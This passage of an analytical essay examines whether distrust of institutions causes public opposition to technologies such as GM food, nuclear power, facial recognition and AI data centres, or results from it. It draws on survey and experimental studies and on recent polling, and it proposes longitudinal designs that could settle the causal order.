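In 2005 Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon compared the two models using three sets of survey data about GM food in Britain. They concluded that trust in regulators was an expression of how acceptable people found GM food, not a cause of it. People's overall feeling about GM food accounted for a large part of the links between trust, perceived risk, perceived benefit and acceptance. This is the best direct evidence against the causal chain, but it has the same weakness as the invented example, since interviewers questioned each person only once. Britons had also been arguing about GM food for several years by then, so their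 trust and their attitudes had had time to influence each other. Rousselière and Rousselière (2009) allowed for this in a European survey by treating trust, perceived risk and acceptance as opinions that people may form at the same time.

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued in 2001 that trust matters less than most researchers assumed, whether it affects perceived risk or is affected by it. Trust and perceived risk typically correlated at only about 0.3, so they shared about 9% of their variation. Sjöberg's explanation was that people think there are limits to what science and experts know. Members of the public and politicians believed that technology has many unknown effects, and people who believed this more strongly saw more risk. A person can therefore consider an expert honest and competent and still worry about effects that nobody, including the expert, has discovered yet,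 and a company can't address that worry by proving its honesty.

Later work on GM food also found a small role for trust. *Why Rational Argument Fails* (2018) reports that acceptance rose with institutional trust and with knowledge of the GM debate, but that both had only a minor influence. People who believed in the sanctity of food were less accepting.

### When trust matters most

People plausibly rely on trust most when they know little themselves. In 2000, Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich reported evidence for this from a survey of 90 American students about 25 hazards. Students who trusted the authorities saw less risk and more benefit, but only for hazards they felt they knew little about. If that is right, distrust should matter most for new technologies.

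Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, repeated the study with 1,070 people and 33 hazards, including nuclear power and biotechnology, and published their plan in advance. People who trusted the authorities saw less risk, and the link was slightly stronger among those who felt well informed. One standard deviation more trust went with 0.18 standard deviations less perceived risk among people who felt they knew a lot, and 0.15 among people who felt they knew little. The difference is too small to matter in practice, but it is in the opposite direction from the earlier result. How much people felt they knew made no detectable difference to the link between trust and perceived benefit.

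The new sample was young and consisted of students in Germany and the Netherlands, plus Americans who take online surveys, so it doesn't represent the public of any country. But it is much larger than the original, and I would now put little weight on the claim that trust matters most to people who know least.

In a test they had not specified in advance, Pauer and colleagues found that trust mattered a little more to people who felt they had less control over a hazard than they wanted. This makes sense, because someone who can avoid GM food by reading a label has less need to trust its regulator.

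In *Trust and Risk Perception* (2021), Siegrist reviewed the literature and concluded that trust matters more for some hazards and groups than for others. Most of the studies were surveys, which provide little evidence about causes, so Siegrist called for more experiments.

### Experiments and repeated surveys

An earlier experiment on GM food had found evidence against the view that distrust causes opposition. Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl, in *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods*, first measured the attitudes of 1,405 consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and the UK. They then gave people information about GM beer or yoghurt, attributing it to an industry association, a consumer organisation or the government. The source made very little difference to people's attitudes, and how much they trusted it depended largely on what they already thought of GM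 food.

This is stronger evidence than a single survey because the researchers chose who saw which source. But they changed only the named source of a piece of information, and reading about yoghurt does little to change anyone's trust in a government. The Cumbrian sheep farmers, who had not opposed nuclear technology, lost their trust over something that affected them much more.

Existing attitudes also affect how people react to news. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, used hypothetical events about GM food in Britain to test Slovic's claim that trust is easier to lose than to gain. Overall, bad news affected trust more than good news did. This held for people in the middle, but people with firm views for or against GM food interpreted the events in line with those views. So a scandal may lower an opponent's trust in a company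 partly because they were already opposed.

Siegrist and Visschers (2013), in *Acceptance of nuclear power*, surveyed the same 463 people in German-speaking Switzerland in autumn 2010, in March 2011 just after the Fukushima accident, and again that October. Acceptance of nuclear power fell only moderately. In a companion paper on the first two surveys, with 790 people, they reported that trust also fell, and that people's trust before the accident strongly predicted their trust afterwards.

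The researchers interpreted this as support for the causal chain, but their statistical model assumed that trust shapes perceived risk and benefit and did not test the reverse. The fall in trust could support either direction of causation. Events in Japan did not show how Swiss managers behaved, so people may have trusted those managers less because their own liking for nuclear power had fallen. Alternatively, people may have lost trust because they reasoned that Swiss managers had given the same assurances as Japanese ones.

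In China, researchers returned to the same area three years after the Fukushima accident. *The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China* reports that perceptions of nuclear risk, except for knowledge, had recovered to varying degrees. People were still more opposed to a nuclear power station in their own city than before the accident.

### Facial recognition and AI

People can judge the police without having heard of facial recognition, so their trust in the police probably doesn't come only from their feelings about the software. In 2019 the Pew Research Center found that 56% of Americans trusted the police to use facial recognition responsibly, while 36% trusted technology companies and 18% trusted advertisers. A general liking or dislike of facial recognition can't explain those differences, because the technology was the same in each case. They could reflect the purpose,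 though, since catching criminals seems more worthwhile than advertising.

In 2020 the criminologist Ben Bradford and colleagues reported that Londoners who trusted the police and saw them as legitimate were more willing to accept live facial recognition, partly because they worried less about privacy. This fits the idea that distrust leads to opposition better than the evidence on GM food does. But the study was a survey, and some people may both trust the police and accept surveillance because they value order highly.

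Studies of AI have mostly questioned each person once, so they can't show whether distrust causes opposition or follows from it. It is also hard to tell whether people oppose data centres because they dislike AI or because they worry about the building itself. According to Gallup's *Energy*, seven in ten Americans oppose building an AI data centre in their area, and 48% of all Americans strongly oppose it. Both figures are higher than for a nuclear plant nearby, even though a data centre carries no risk of a nuclear accident. Researchers could describe the same building to two groups, with the same noise, water use and electricity bills, and tell only one group that it would run AI. If that group objected much more, general dislike of the technology or its makers would explain part of the opposition.

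### The rise in support for nuclear power

American support for nuclear power has grown quickly since 2020 without any large information campaign that could account for it, so other changes may explain the growth. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports the highest share so far of Americans who want the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power. The table combines figures from Gallup and the Pew Research Center.

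| Opinion | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Favour more nuclear plants (Pew) | 43% in 2020 | 59% in 2025 |
| Want more emphasis on nuclear power (Gallup) | 39% in 2021 | 46% in 2026 |
| Favour using nuclear energy for electricity (Gallup) | 55% in 2023 | 61% in 2025 |
| Favour a nuclear plant in their own area (Gallup) | 40% in 2007 | 45% in 2026 |
| Would put wind and solar ahead of fossil fuels (Pew) | 79% in 2020 | 57% in 2026 |

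Part of this is a recovery, since support for using nuclear energy had reached 62% in 2010, the year before Fukushima, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* The rise in willingness to live near a plant is also small enough to be due to chance, because each poll of about 1,000 people has a margin of error of four points.

Knowledge does not seem to have driven the rise in support for nuclear power. In May 2026 Bisconti, a pollster that advises on how to promote nuclear energy, found that Americans felt less well informed about it than a year earlier but were more favourable. It also found that 75% of people who felt very well informed strongly favoured it, which on its own looks like good evidence for the deficit model. Education made little difference either. Gallup (2026) found that 48% of college graduates and 43% of people with no education beyond high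 school wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, a far smaller gap than the one between men (61%) and women (31%).

There is little sign that trust rose. Bisconti describes the present as a time of distrust, and found that the sources of information people rated highest were much the same as in earlier years, with safety experts at a nearby plant and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission near the top. That ranking could stay the same even if trust in every source rose, so trust may still have increased. But the pollsters who recorded the rise in support did not also track trust in nuclear companies, the figure most needed to test the causal chain.

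Energy prices are a more plausible explanation for the rise in support for nuclear power. American households paid roughly 30% more for electricity in 2025 than in 2020. Bisconti found that 44% of people who called energy a very serious problem strongly favoured nuclear energy, compared with 20% of everyone else. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Democrats who wanted the government to encourage nuclear power rose between 2022 and 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up fuel prices.

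Gallup's breakdown by income does not fit this explanation well. High bills hurt poorer households most, but only 35% of people in households earning under $50,000 wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, compared with 58% in households earning $100,000 or more. Gallup also found no significant increase in Americans' energy concerns after the war with Iran began in 2026. People may therefore be responding more to a general sense that the country needs electricity than to their own bills.

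Concern about the climate can explain only part of the rise in support for nuclear power. When Pew asked supporters of new plants for their main reason, 40% said that nuclear power was clean or low in carbon. But Republican support rose by 16 points between 2020 and 2025, while the share of Republicans who would put wind and solar ahead of fossil fuels fell from 65% in 2020 to 28% in 2026. Concern about the climate can therefore explain little of the Republican increase. It is a more plausible explanation for Democrats, most of whom still want more wind and solar power. Leaders of both parties have also backed nuclear power, which would help explain the rise if people take their views on risk from their political group, as Kahan's theory of cultural cognition holds.

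Concerns about health, safety and waste have also generally eased since 2018, while cost remains a main concern, according to ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026), a November survey by a climate advocacy group. Both models predict that perceived risk will fall as support grows, so this doesn't help to choose between them. But expensive electricity doesn't make reactors safer, so if a greater need for power made people less afraid of them, that would favour the associationist model.

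Bisconti's message tests also suggest that perceived benefit affects support for nuclear power. In 2025, interviewers showed people a graph in which nuclear plants ran at full output more of the time than other kinds of power station, and the share strongly in favour of nuclear power rose from 29% to 44%. In 2026, people read eight statements, half of them about safety, and the share rose only from 30% to 33%. The 2025 increase may not have lasted, because interviewers repeated the question straight after showing the graph. The two tests also differed in format, so their subjects may not explain all of the difference in results.

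### Data that would settle the order

Pollsters could learn much more by surveying the same people at least three times, about a year apart. Among people who accepted nuclear power equally at the start, they could check whether those with less trust had turned against it a year later. Among people who started with equal trust, they could check whether those who liked nuclear power less had lost more trust. If both happened, distrust and opposition would be reinforcing each other, as Slovic suspected. Pew already regularly surveys members of a standing panel, so it would mainly need to add a question about trust and repeat it.

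Such a study could still mislead if something else, such as a change in party loyalty, affected trust first and acceptance later. A scandal that damaged trust in a regulator without revealing anything about the technology would be a better test. The BSE beef scandal came close, because it discredited food regulators shortly before GM food reached European shops. Researchers who had questioned the same families before and after the scandal could have seen whether those who lost the most trust later objected most to GM food.

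An experiment with real institutions would provide even stronger evidence. A government planning several waste stores could choose at random which towns got a local board with the power to close the site, the measure Slovic's students had valued most. It could survey residents of all the towns before and after. If residents with a board came to trust the operator more but still refused the store, distrust was not the reason they had opposed it.
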